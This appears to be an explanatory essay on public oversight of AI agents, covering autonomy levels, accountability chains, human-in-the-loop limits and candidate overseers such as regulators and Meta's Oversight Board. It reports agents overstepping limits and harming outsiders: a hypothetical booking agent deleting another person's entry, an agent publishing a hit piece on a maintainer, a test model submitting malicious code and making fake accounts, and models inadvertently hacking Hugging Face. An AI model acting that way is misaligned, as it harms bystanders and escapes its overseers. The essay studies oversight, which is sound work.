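# Public oversight of autonomous AI systems: who should hold it and which mechanisms exist now

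## What it means for the public to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement, to reach a goal set by someone. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, an email account, a calendar or a payment form. When a user asks for a hotel, a chatbot replies with text, but an agent with the right tools can open the hotel's website and book the room. Because agents act on systems that other people also use, their mistakes can affect people who never chose to use an agent.

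Public oversight means scrutiny by the public, or by bodies that answer to it, with some means of making the overseen party respond. A regulator exercises it when it demands a company's records, as does a researcher, more weakly, who publicizes a flaw and presses the company to fix it.

### What counts as an agent

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products as of 31 December 2025, provides a usable one. It draws four properties from earlier work and includes only products that have all four.

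Autonomy means the system makes consequential decisions without human input at every step. Goal complexity means it can work through a broad objective by breaking it into smaller ones; in practice, the team looked for systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. Action on its environment means it changes something outside the conversation, which requires write access to a computer and a choice among tools. Generality means it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks, so a script that reorders printer paper when stocks are low does not qualify.

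An agent's ability to act on its environment matters most to the public. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on what it wrote, while an agent can do the harm directly. Whether an agent is general-purpose should matter less. Their survey left out specialised agents to focus on products with the broadest impact, but an agent that only manages restaurant tables can still give away the wrong table. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents more broadly, as any AI systems with tools that let them act. That definition probably better covers the systems that affect outsiders.

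### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. It treats the level as a design decision, because the same model with the same tools can run at any of the five, depending on how often its developer makes it stop and consult the user. Here is how planning a weekend away would work at each level.

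| Level | User's role | The weekend away |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user searches for trains and writes to the hotel; the agent suggests wording on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and split it. The agent compares trains while the user picks a hotel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, stopping to ask whether the user prefers the coast or a city. |
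| L4 | Approver | The agent picks train and hotel, and returns only for card details and a yes before it pays. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent books a trip every spring within a budget. The user can read its log and can switch it off, nothing else. |

The labels are easy to confuse with those of another scale, by Morris and colleagues, which name the AI's role. That scale uses "consultant" for the AI at level 2, while this one uses it for the human at level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions that presents both scales, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Staufer and colleagues, however, put Perplexity's Comet browser at L4 to L5 and some office agents at L5 once a business has set them running. Much of this disagreement may be about wording, because L5 means that the user has no way to take part in the task while it runs. A routine program that updates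 customer records whenever an email arrives can fit that description.

An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding more and more user involvement until it passes. An outside body could use such a test to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and would need to renew the certificate whenever the tools or the setting changed. But an incompetent agent that never consults anyone would fail the early rounds and receive a low autonomy rating, even though bystanders have the most reason to worry about that kind of agent.

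### One cancelled booking, five parties

A deployed agent usually involves a chain of parties. A model developer trains the underlying language model. An agent builder turns that model into a product by adding instructions, tools and permission settings. A deployer uses the product in its own business or service, and a user gives it a task. An affected third party is a person or organisation that the task affects but that is neither the agent's user nor its customer. One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. But nearly all the products in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so most builders use another company's model.

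Suppose an events firm gives its staff a booking agent. Ana, an employee, asks it to get the village hall for Saturday the 14th. The hall keeps its calendar on a web page where any registered hirer can add or remove an entry. The agent finds that a man named Ben has already booked that date for his daughter's birthday. It removes his entry, adds the firm's, and reports that the hall is booked.

The model developer has the least context. It receives requests from thousands of customers' products. Anthropic wrote in its study that it has no reliable way to join those requests into sessions, or to tell whether the financial trades its model orders go through. A request to delete a calendar entry would look like any other. The developer can still intervene by retraining the model or cutting a customer off.

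The agent's builder could have prevented the trouble most easily, by making the agent stop before deleting anything it had not created, but the builder knew nothing about this hall. Staufer and colleagues describe the same division of knowledge in HubSpot's Breeze, a kit businesses use to make their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting where those agents will be used, while the businesses have no way to inspect the underlying model.

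The events firm, as deployer, chose the agent's permissions, may hold a log, and can withdraw the agent's login. But it may not be able to stop a single run. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent for four of the 30 products, and some business platforms only let the deployer stop every agent at once. Ana could have learned what happened by opening the log, but she had read "hall booked" and had no reason to look.

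Ben finds out that the entry was removed when he gets an automatic email or arrives at the hall. He will suspect the caretaker long before he suspects software, because most agents have no documented practice of telling outsiders that they are AI. He can complain to the hall, but it is also an affected third party and knows only which account removed the entry.

So the people with the strongest reason to ask questions have the least information. Staufer and colleagues use the term "accountability diffusion" for the general condition in which no single party clearly bears responsibility. Singapore's government published guidance on the problem in January 2026. The guidance advises organisations to divide responsibilities along the whole chain, including with outside model developers, and to give users enough information to hold them to account, according to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic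 AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS. That would help Ana but not Ben, who is not a user.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on his character. Its operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that this person had run the agent on separate accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. In effect, one unknown person built, deployed and used the agent, and left it running for six days after the attack. Even Shambaugh, who had studied the evidence more closely than almost anyone, could not be sure what had happened. He put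 the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the piece, and 5% that a human had posed as an AI.

### Why the user's supervision is not public oversight

When product designers and lawmakers write about oversight, they often have in mind a "human in the loop", someone like Ana who watches or approves an agent's actions while it works. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT Agent that they were "always in control", and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

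But Ana answers to her employer, who wants the hall. If the agent had paused to ask her whether to remove the existing booking, she might well have said yes, and Ben would have lost his Saturday even though the check worked as designed. The autonomy scale has the same gap, since all five levels describe how closely the user is involved and none of them includes Ben. Moving an agent from L5 down to L2 gives Ana more say, which helps Ben only if she cares about him. MJ Rathbun's operator could review every reply but, by their own account, usually told the agent "you respond, dont ask me".

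Ana also sees only one run. If the same product has been removing other people's entries from forty calendars, only someone who can look across many deployments will notice the pattern.

### What a human in the loop catches

Even for protecting the user, this arrangement is weaker than it sounds. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, gives the fullest version of this argument. It holds that a person can intervene usefully only if they already know what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and have control over how it works. Builders tend to provide ways to intervene, in the form of pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the other three conditions. When something goes wrong, the user then becomes a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes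 the blame for a failure that others shaped.

Their evidence is strongest on information and time. They cite a study of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Anyone checking the work would have had to read 7,230 words.

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

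This evidence comes from one laboratory running tests under set conditions, and its staff had the training and time to go back. If anything, that makes the finding about information more worrying. It is weak evidence about authority, because the scientists ran the agents themselves and could presumably stop them whenever they liked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides better evidence, from interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, and one explained that another team had set the agents up and probably chosen the model. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. Many reviewed the work afterwards by trusting the agent's stated plan as a record of what it had done. The researchers suspect that live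 monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were short, but that explanation becomes less convincing as agents run for longer.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which has a product to promote, reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, which may well have made them careless.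 But the decline within sessions looks like fatigue, which real users also experience.

Two of Anthropic's other findings are evidence against dismissing human review entirely. When its agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans, so people do push back when the question seems worth their attention. In its earlier study, experienced users let the agent run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening, which seems plausible. In the same study, Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions its models take through customers' software have a human in the loop in some way. However, that figure counts people who appear to be present, which would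 include nearly all the testers who approved a dangerous command.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team users of its programming agent, with most of its other apps following from late October. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It might have saved Ben's booking, which Ana would not have done. It also moves supervision from the user to Anthropic, without giving Ben any more say than before. Anthropic writes the rules, runs the check and arranges the tests of how well it works.

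### Four tests of an overseer

Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the burden of supervision that now rests on users. They call for usable records, named people who can halt a run, and rights to logs and independent review that are agreed before anything fails. An overseer outside the chain of builders, deployers and users needs information, competence, independence and the power to obtain a response. This list adapts Passi and Singh's components of good supervision, with some regrouping and one addition.

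Information means access to what the agent did, whom it affected and how its makers built and tested it. This access must be available even when the company would rather not give it. A log that Ben can see only if the events firm chooses to show it is not enough.

Competence is the ability to make sense of that material in the time available. Any inspector who checked only the final number would have accepted the fruit fly result. A regulator with 7,230 words of agent messages for every minor complaint needs staff and software to read them, as well as the legal right to do so.

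Public oversight requires independence, which a user's oversight of their own tool does not. An overseer acting for the public has to be able to report bad news without losing its income, its access or its job. Anthropic knows more about Claude's failures than any outsider does, but it cannot be independent when it judges itself.

An overseer has the power to obtain a response if it can make the overseen party answer a question, hand over a record, repair the fault, pay for the damage or switch the agent off. Shambaugh was independent and more competent than most victims would be, and he got some information once the operator chose to give it. But he could only make requests. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and he asked GitHub, the site where the agent had been posting its code, to keep the agent's account up as a public record.

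## Why the public has a claim to oversee AI agents

The case for letting Shambaugh, or the public on his behalf, do more than ask rests on four claims, though no single author makes the whole argument. First, agents act on people who never agreed to deal with the companies behind them. Second, those companies have reasons not to look for faults or report them. Third, people subject to consequential power have a right to an account of it and a way to contest it. Fourth, outsiders find faults that insiders miss. None of these claims is enough alone, and some apply to fewer agents than their defenders suggest.

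### People who never agreed to anything

A customer who dislikes an agent can complain to the seller or buy another one, but Ben, who lost his hall booking to an agent he had never heard of, could do neither. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that society still lacks institutions for settling who is responsible when agents' decisions affect the wider public.

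People with technical skill can also end up in Ben's position. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

Still, people harmed strangers long before there were agents, and the law usually deals with the harm afterwards. Governments don't inspect dog owners, for example, but they do inspect cars, because a pedestrian cannot judge a stranger's brakes and a payment after the crash may come too late. So the lack of an agreement explains why Ben could not protect himself, but it doesn't show that the public should do it for him. That depends partly on whether the companies can be relied on to check that their own agents are safe.

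### Reasons not to look

The events firm has its hall, and opening the agent's log could only cost it money or embarrassment.

Developers face a similar pull on a larger scale. Cohen and Suzor (2024) warn in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that companies under-report their own incidents, especially when they can dispute which events count. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, blames competition and cites Anthropic as the example. In February 2026, Anthropic largely dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

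There is evidence on the other side. OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face hack. In September 2026 it also announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that at first only trusted testers would have access to the most powerful of those abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as wanting, before their planned share offerings, investors to see a sound, fast-growing business and governments to see an acceptable risk. Candour can serve both aims, and an announcement that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model.

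A company doesn't win customers by announcing that its agent deletes other people's calendar entries, so the incentive problem is probably worst for dull faults that affect outsiders a little at a time. This fits the evidence better than the broader claim that companies hide whatever goes wrong.

### Power and the duty to explain it

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has done the most to connect AI with the theory of legitimate power. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he writes that one party has power over another when it can get them to do what they otherwise would not, by affecting their interests, options or beliefs. Power grows with its degree (how strongly it affects someone), its scope (how much of their life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one party can affect). He thinks an AI system can itself hold power if it can substantially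 affect someone, could have done otherwise and is under nobody's effective control. It doesn't have to be conscious or morally responsible.

The duty to explain comes from a companion paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022), which starts from three values: freedom from wrongful interference, equal standing among citizens, and a community's control over its shared life. Power over others is in tension with all three, even when the powerful use it well. They must therefore justify what they use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right, and a wise and kindly dictator can justify the purpose but not the other two.

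Lazar's standards for how power is exercised include limits on the power, publicly known rules applied consistently, and a way to challenge decisions. His standard for who exercises it is that the people have authorised them through democratic processes. Both require publicity, by which he means that people can find out whether the powerful meet these standards. People can't hold an official to a rule unless they can tell whether the official broke it, and they can't give informed authorisation to a power they know nothing about.

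Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one privately and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some rubbish but cannot prove that the town appointed anyone. Lazar concludes that the constable has no authority over you, because the town tried to grant it in secret and failed.

On this argument, the public has a claim as well as the victim, because everyone shares the right to settle who exercises power and how. If someone without the right to decide makes a correct decision, the person it affects may have little to complain of, but everyone else still does. Lazar therefore thinks companies and governments owe explanations primarily to the political community. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to when the community asks.

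His argument covers only high-stakes power that governs, which means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. It would apply to an agent that decides welfare claims, but not to one that books a village hall for one Saturday.

Model developers are a harder case. Many products share a model, so one developer's choice about whether agents may delete entries they did not create could affect thousands of shared calendars. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. The head of the company that makes it could change decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. It is debatable whether a software default governs a calendar in the same sense, since the hall could tighten its permissions. The argument firmly supports public oversight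 of agents in governing roles and supports oversight of developers' general rules fairly well. It gives little support to an inquiry into a single booking, so Ben has to rely on the simpler idea that whoever disrupts someone's arrangements owes them an explanation.

### A way to answer back

An explanation is of little use to people who cannot act on it. Cohen and Suzor of Queensland University of Technology argue for "public contestability", meaning that people outside a company can challenge its decisions and the company has to respond. They say this requires that people can organise, that power is divided among bodies that check one another, and that the public has information the company does not control.

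Companies have tended to offer consultation instead. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) calls such efforts a promising start that falls short of democratic legitimacy, though the paper is explicitly a thought experiment, and one of its unproven premises is that AI will transform power relationships dramatically. Cohen and Suzor object, more practically, that the company picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Votes also work badly for harms that fall on a few people. In a poll about calendar agents, a large majority would choose convenience over protecting Ben.

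They acknowledge a weakness in their own proposal. Organising takes time and money, companies listen more to groups that bring in revenue, and formal channels can end up serving whoever was already good at using them. They therefore want several routes open at once, so that a group that fails in one can try another.

### What outsiders notice

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme is the best evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss. An automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits, based on income averaging that the government had no right to use. Recipients knew something was wrong because they knew their own earnings. As Cohen and Suzor recount, it took complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission to expose the errors and the illegality.

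But a whistleblower set off the press coverage, so insiders had noticed too. Outsiders contributed both knowledge and persistence.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models to look for problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 model better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models more vulnerable in simulated misuse. This is good evidence for having outsiders test a developer's models, but poor evidence for *public* oversight, because both testers were AI developers with much the same interests.

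### Lawsuits, competition and delay

One reply to these arguments is that companies already have enough reason to be careful, because they can lose lawsuits and lose customers to safer rivals.

Competition is the weaker of these two pressures in preventing harm to outsiders. Ben isn't a customer, so his displeasure doesn't hurt the agent's builder unless it becomes public. If customers want speed, competition may even make builders less careful, as Anthropic's retreat from its promise suggests.

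Liability does more, especially for a company such as Hugging Face, which has engineers who can trace an intrusion and lawyers who can act on it. Most people would find it harder to sue. Cohen and Suzor list several obstacles to group lawsuits over AI. Claimants need a recognised legal ground and proof of who caused the harm, some courts require a concrete injury, and low expected damages deter lawyers. Ben could not prove who caused his harm, because he does not know that an agent was involved. The objection therefore holds for large losses with an identifiable culprit, but when losses are small and scattered, someone has to uncover the facts before anyone can be held liable.

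Scrutiny also delays products, including useful ones. Cohen and Suzor accept that dividing power slows decisions, and consider this part of its purpose. They cite Uber, where co-founder Travis Kalanick held shares with extra votes and controlled three board seats. The company grew fast under him but had many scandals, after which its board diluted his control. The example shows that speed can do harm, but not that any given review is worth the delay. Making users wait a month for an agent that sorts their own photographs would protect almost nobody. Lazar gives the most sensible answer, which is to demand less when the stakes are lower. The objection still applies to the many agents that rarely affect outsiders.

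### Whether laypeople can judge

Overseeing AI agents does not require understanding how a neural network works. If it did, the public would have no claim to it, since most people cannot read a neural network and even the engineers who build one often cannot say why it works.

Lazar answers that publicity requires much less. A "reasonably competent" citizen needs to learn which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who had authorised it. People ask the same questions about planning decisions and school admissions. In Ben's case, the questions are whether the agent had permission to remove other people's entries and who gave it, and nobody needs mathematics to understand the answers.

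A tougher version of the objection comes from medicine. A patient offered two treatments would choose the one that works better, even if no doctor could explain why. Lazar replies that this is reasonable because trials can measure whether the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors want their patients to recover. These conditions are also a useful test for agents. Ana can check whether she got the hall, and the agent is working for her, so she can accept not knowing much about how it works. Ben has no trial results and no grounds for trust, and the agent was working against his interest.

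Almeida and colleagues note that agents also act faster than people can supervise, and that the usual proposal is to have more software monitor them. They fear this leaves humans too little role in oversight, and want people to lead audits and record the goals they give to agents. Anthropic's tests of its automated check are evidence against having people inspect every action, but somebody still has to decide what such a check should block. These decisions require expertise, so the public should make them through bodies with skilled staff rather than leave them to the companies.

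### The encryption findings of December 2026

Openness can also help attackers. The most difficult version of this objection comes from events in December 2026 involving cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret.

On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. One of the three was the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects government communications and breaks foreign codes. They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published the companies' own account, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying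 mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. The statement does not name the affected algorithms.

Anthropic publishes such work when it judges the danger to be low. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two schemes and explained that they affected no system in use. The December findings do affect systems in use, and because those systems are slow to replace, publishing an attack would give criminals a long head start. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

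Secrecy also caused problems because it left experts to guess, as the security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. One expert worked backwards from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the weakness might lie in 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used type of encryption. Another passed on a similar rumour from an unnamed source. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that knock out important systems. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that other specialists urged calm and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

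The government's role is even less clear. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, after months of private talks. It also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the reports of a pause, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that it did not say whether it had asked for one.

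Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that modern cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the matter.

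This case defeats the demand that companies publish everything they find, but not Lazar's publicity requirement, which concerns the use of power. People can judge how power is used without knowing how to carry out the attack. Deciding who may know about a flaw in everybody's encryption is itself a considerable use of power. The public could safely learn who made that decision, under what rule, who outside the informed group reviews it, and when the secrecy will end. The companies have answered part of this by describing their consultation with the government, though they say they reported "promptly" and withhold the dates that would let readers check. The dates could reveal how fast their models are improving, which may be a good reason to withhold them, but the companies do not give a reason.

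Whether to name the algorithms is harder to decide. Naming them would help defenders choose what to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look for weaknesses. The guidance already seems to reveal some of this information, which weakens the case for withholding the names, though guesses based on it could be wrong.

A sensible compromise is to enable more people to judge. Soghoian wants the government to brief academic cryptographers and let them speak, and wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, rather than the NSA to speak for the government. The NSA has the information, the competence and apparently the power to get a response, but it lacks independence because an agency that breaks codes may prefer some weaknesses to remain. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can check.

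Companies cannot use this case to justify much other secrecy. The secret here is a weapon that an AI system helped to find, whereas the record of an agent deleting Ben's booking would help no attacker. Logs may contain personal details or trade secrets, but a company can show those to an inspector in confidence. Cohen and Suzor point out that governments also keep some papers secret, such as cabinet documents, under limits that the public can see and dispute. The same standard could apply to companies.

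### Seeing without being able to act

The last objection comes from people who favour accountability. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that making a system visible does not make anyone answer for it. Disclosure can overwhelm readers with material, and shaming works only on people who are vulnerable to it.

Later experience supports them, showing that a company that chooses what to reveal can influence its critics while appearing open. Cohen and Suzor describe how social media companies set up public archives of political advertisements, whose contents then influenced which stories journalists covered during elections. Some of the platforms also blocked researchers who tried to collect their own data.

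This objection largely succeeds against disclosure alone. The reply is to attach consequences to disclosure. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions in individual cases, and Meta must comply. The Board's broader recommendations are not binding, so it tracks and publishes what Meta does about them. A founding member who defends the Board in Just Security admits that Meta chose many of its first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it.

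Overseers with formal power can also fail if they don't explain their decisions. In late 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the authority to do so, and its job was to protect the company's public mission, but it did not give staff or investors clear and persuasive reasons. Employees threatened to resign, investors pressed for Altman's return, and within days he was back and most of the board was leaving.

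## Who could hold oversight

No existing body clearly passes all four tests for overseeing AI agents: information, competence, independence and the power to obtain a response. Which of these a body lacks usually depends on who created and funds it.

### The case for one expert regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body. By August the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed in *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerages must join it and fund it through fees. It can demand their records, fine them and bar people from the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises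 it.

A single AI regulator would have advantages. Few people can interpret an agent's logs, and one employer that paid well could hire enough of them to be useful. The regulator could compare reports from many companies and notice that the same agent had been deleting other people's bookings in forty places. Ben would have one address to write to. One regulator is also easier to blame than six overlapping bodies, which matters in a field where responsibility already tends to be divided among many parties.

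FINRA's record is less encouraging. It examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which ran through an advisory business outside its remit. A regulator for the most advanced models could likewise miss harm outside its remit. The events firm whose agent deleted Ben's booking develops no models, so the regulator might have no right to question it. Agents also work across borders, beyond a national regulator's jurisdiction. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* lists international channels for complaints, mainly in the UN system, but finds their enforcement weak.

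A regulator also needs some independence from politicians. Writing in Just Security, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department classed the company as a "supply chain risk". Some observers called this political retaliation. If they are right, the same administration could easily use a regulator under its orders to retaliate further.

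Governments have also set up AI security institutes, which test models but do not regulate them. Britain's started in 2023 with £100 million of public money but no legal power to demand a model from anyone, so it has depended on what companies agree to show it. Its researchers are competent, but one of its own tests accidentally affected someone outside the institute. In that test, run in July 2026 with internet access switched on, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published an account and said that no harm resulted. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the British institute with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain agents that summer.

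### What a legislature can get hold of

An elected legislature has the best claim to speak for the public. It can summon witnesses, demand papers and change the law, and taxes pay for it. But it usually lacks time and technical staff.

The Australian Senate committee investigating Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme, also struggled to get information. It asked for the government's legal advice on the scheme, and ministers refused to hand it over. The committee eventually called for a Royal Commission, which has stronger powers to compel evidence. A new government set one up in 2022, and the commission obtained the advice. The Senate's persistence mattered, but the evidence came out only after an election had removed from office the people with a reason to withhold it.

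A legislative committee might have more success investigating a private developer than a minister, because a developer cannot claim a minister's privileges. It would still have to choose its cases, and legislators will investigate a breach at a large company long before they investigate a system that manages a village hall's calendar.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The main precedent for an independent board is the Oversight Board, which Meta, then called Facebook, announced in 2018. It had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). It rules on posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so its record is only indirect evidence about overseeing AI agents, but no other technology company has built anything closely comparable.

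The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) set out how a case reaches the Board. Someone whose post Meta removed, or who reported another person's post, must first use up Meta's own appeals. They then have 15 days to apply to the Board, and they need an active Facebook or Instagram account. Someone who is harmed by a post but has never joined either platform therefore cannot appeal, which is roughly Ben's position. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear, a panel of five decides each one in private, and the whole Board reviews the draft decision.

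Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it has to act on them only if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity. When the Board recommends a change to Meta's rules, Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days. Meta can also refuse to provide information that it judges the Board does not reasonably need. A board with the same powers over booking agents could order a company to restore Ben's entry, but could only recommend that the agent stop deleting entries it had not made.

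Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, points out that even the Board's binding decisions have force only for as long as Meta agrees that they do. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), she gives the Board more credit than many early critics did. She finds that it has achieved meaningful independence, pushed Meta into real reforms and exposed systems that nobody outside the company could see. But she criticizes it for avoiding the hardest questions, which it was created to address, and for never properly explaining the view of free speech behind its rulings.

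#### Who pays for the Board

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. It also picks the trustees, who formally appoint the members the Board has chosen. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct. These rules protect individual rulings fairly well, since Meta cannot punish a decision by reclaiming funds or firing the members who made it.

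Meta's Oversight Board still depends on Meta for its future funding. Meta had put more than $200 million into the Board by early 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut its funding sharply, had signalled more cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta had also been referring fewer cases to the Board. A month later, the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced new money to keep it running through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the sum at $13 million, citing Reuters, and mentioned an earlier promise of at least $30 million a year. If the $13 million is meant to cover the extra year, it is less than half the annual amount promised earlier.

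#### What the Board has changed

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions. Its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. That figure probably overstates both Meta's compliance and the Board's influence, because a nearly identical 74% in the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does.

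Some effects are easier to verify. Meta used to remove posts automatically when the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", appeared near the name of a person or group it had labelled dangerous. The Board objected that the word is not always praise. After Meta adopted most of its proposals, the Board's data team counted 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. More speech stayed up, but the count does not measure whether any of it glorified violence. Douek had earlier made a similar criticism of the Board for tracking whether Meta follows its advice rather than whether people are better off.

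The most serious evidence against the Board comes from January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its hate-speech rules. The Board could overrule Meta about individual posts, but Meta changed the rules for billions of users without it. The Board protested that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reported that critics were asking what the Board was for.

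#### A comparable body with a basis in law

EU law gives social media users a right to take disputes to certified independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, handles far more cases than the Oversight Board. The centre made over 1,500 decisions in its first ten months, to the end of August 2025, and more than three-quarters went against the platform, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026.

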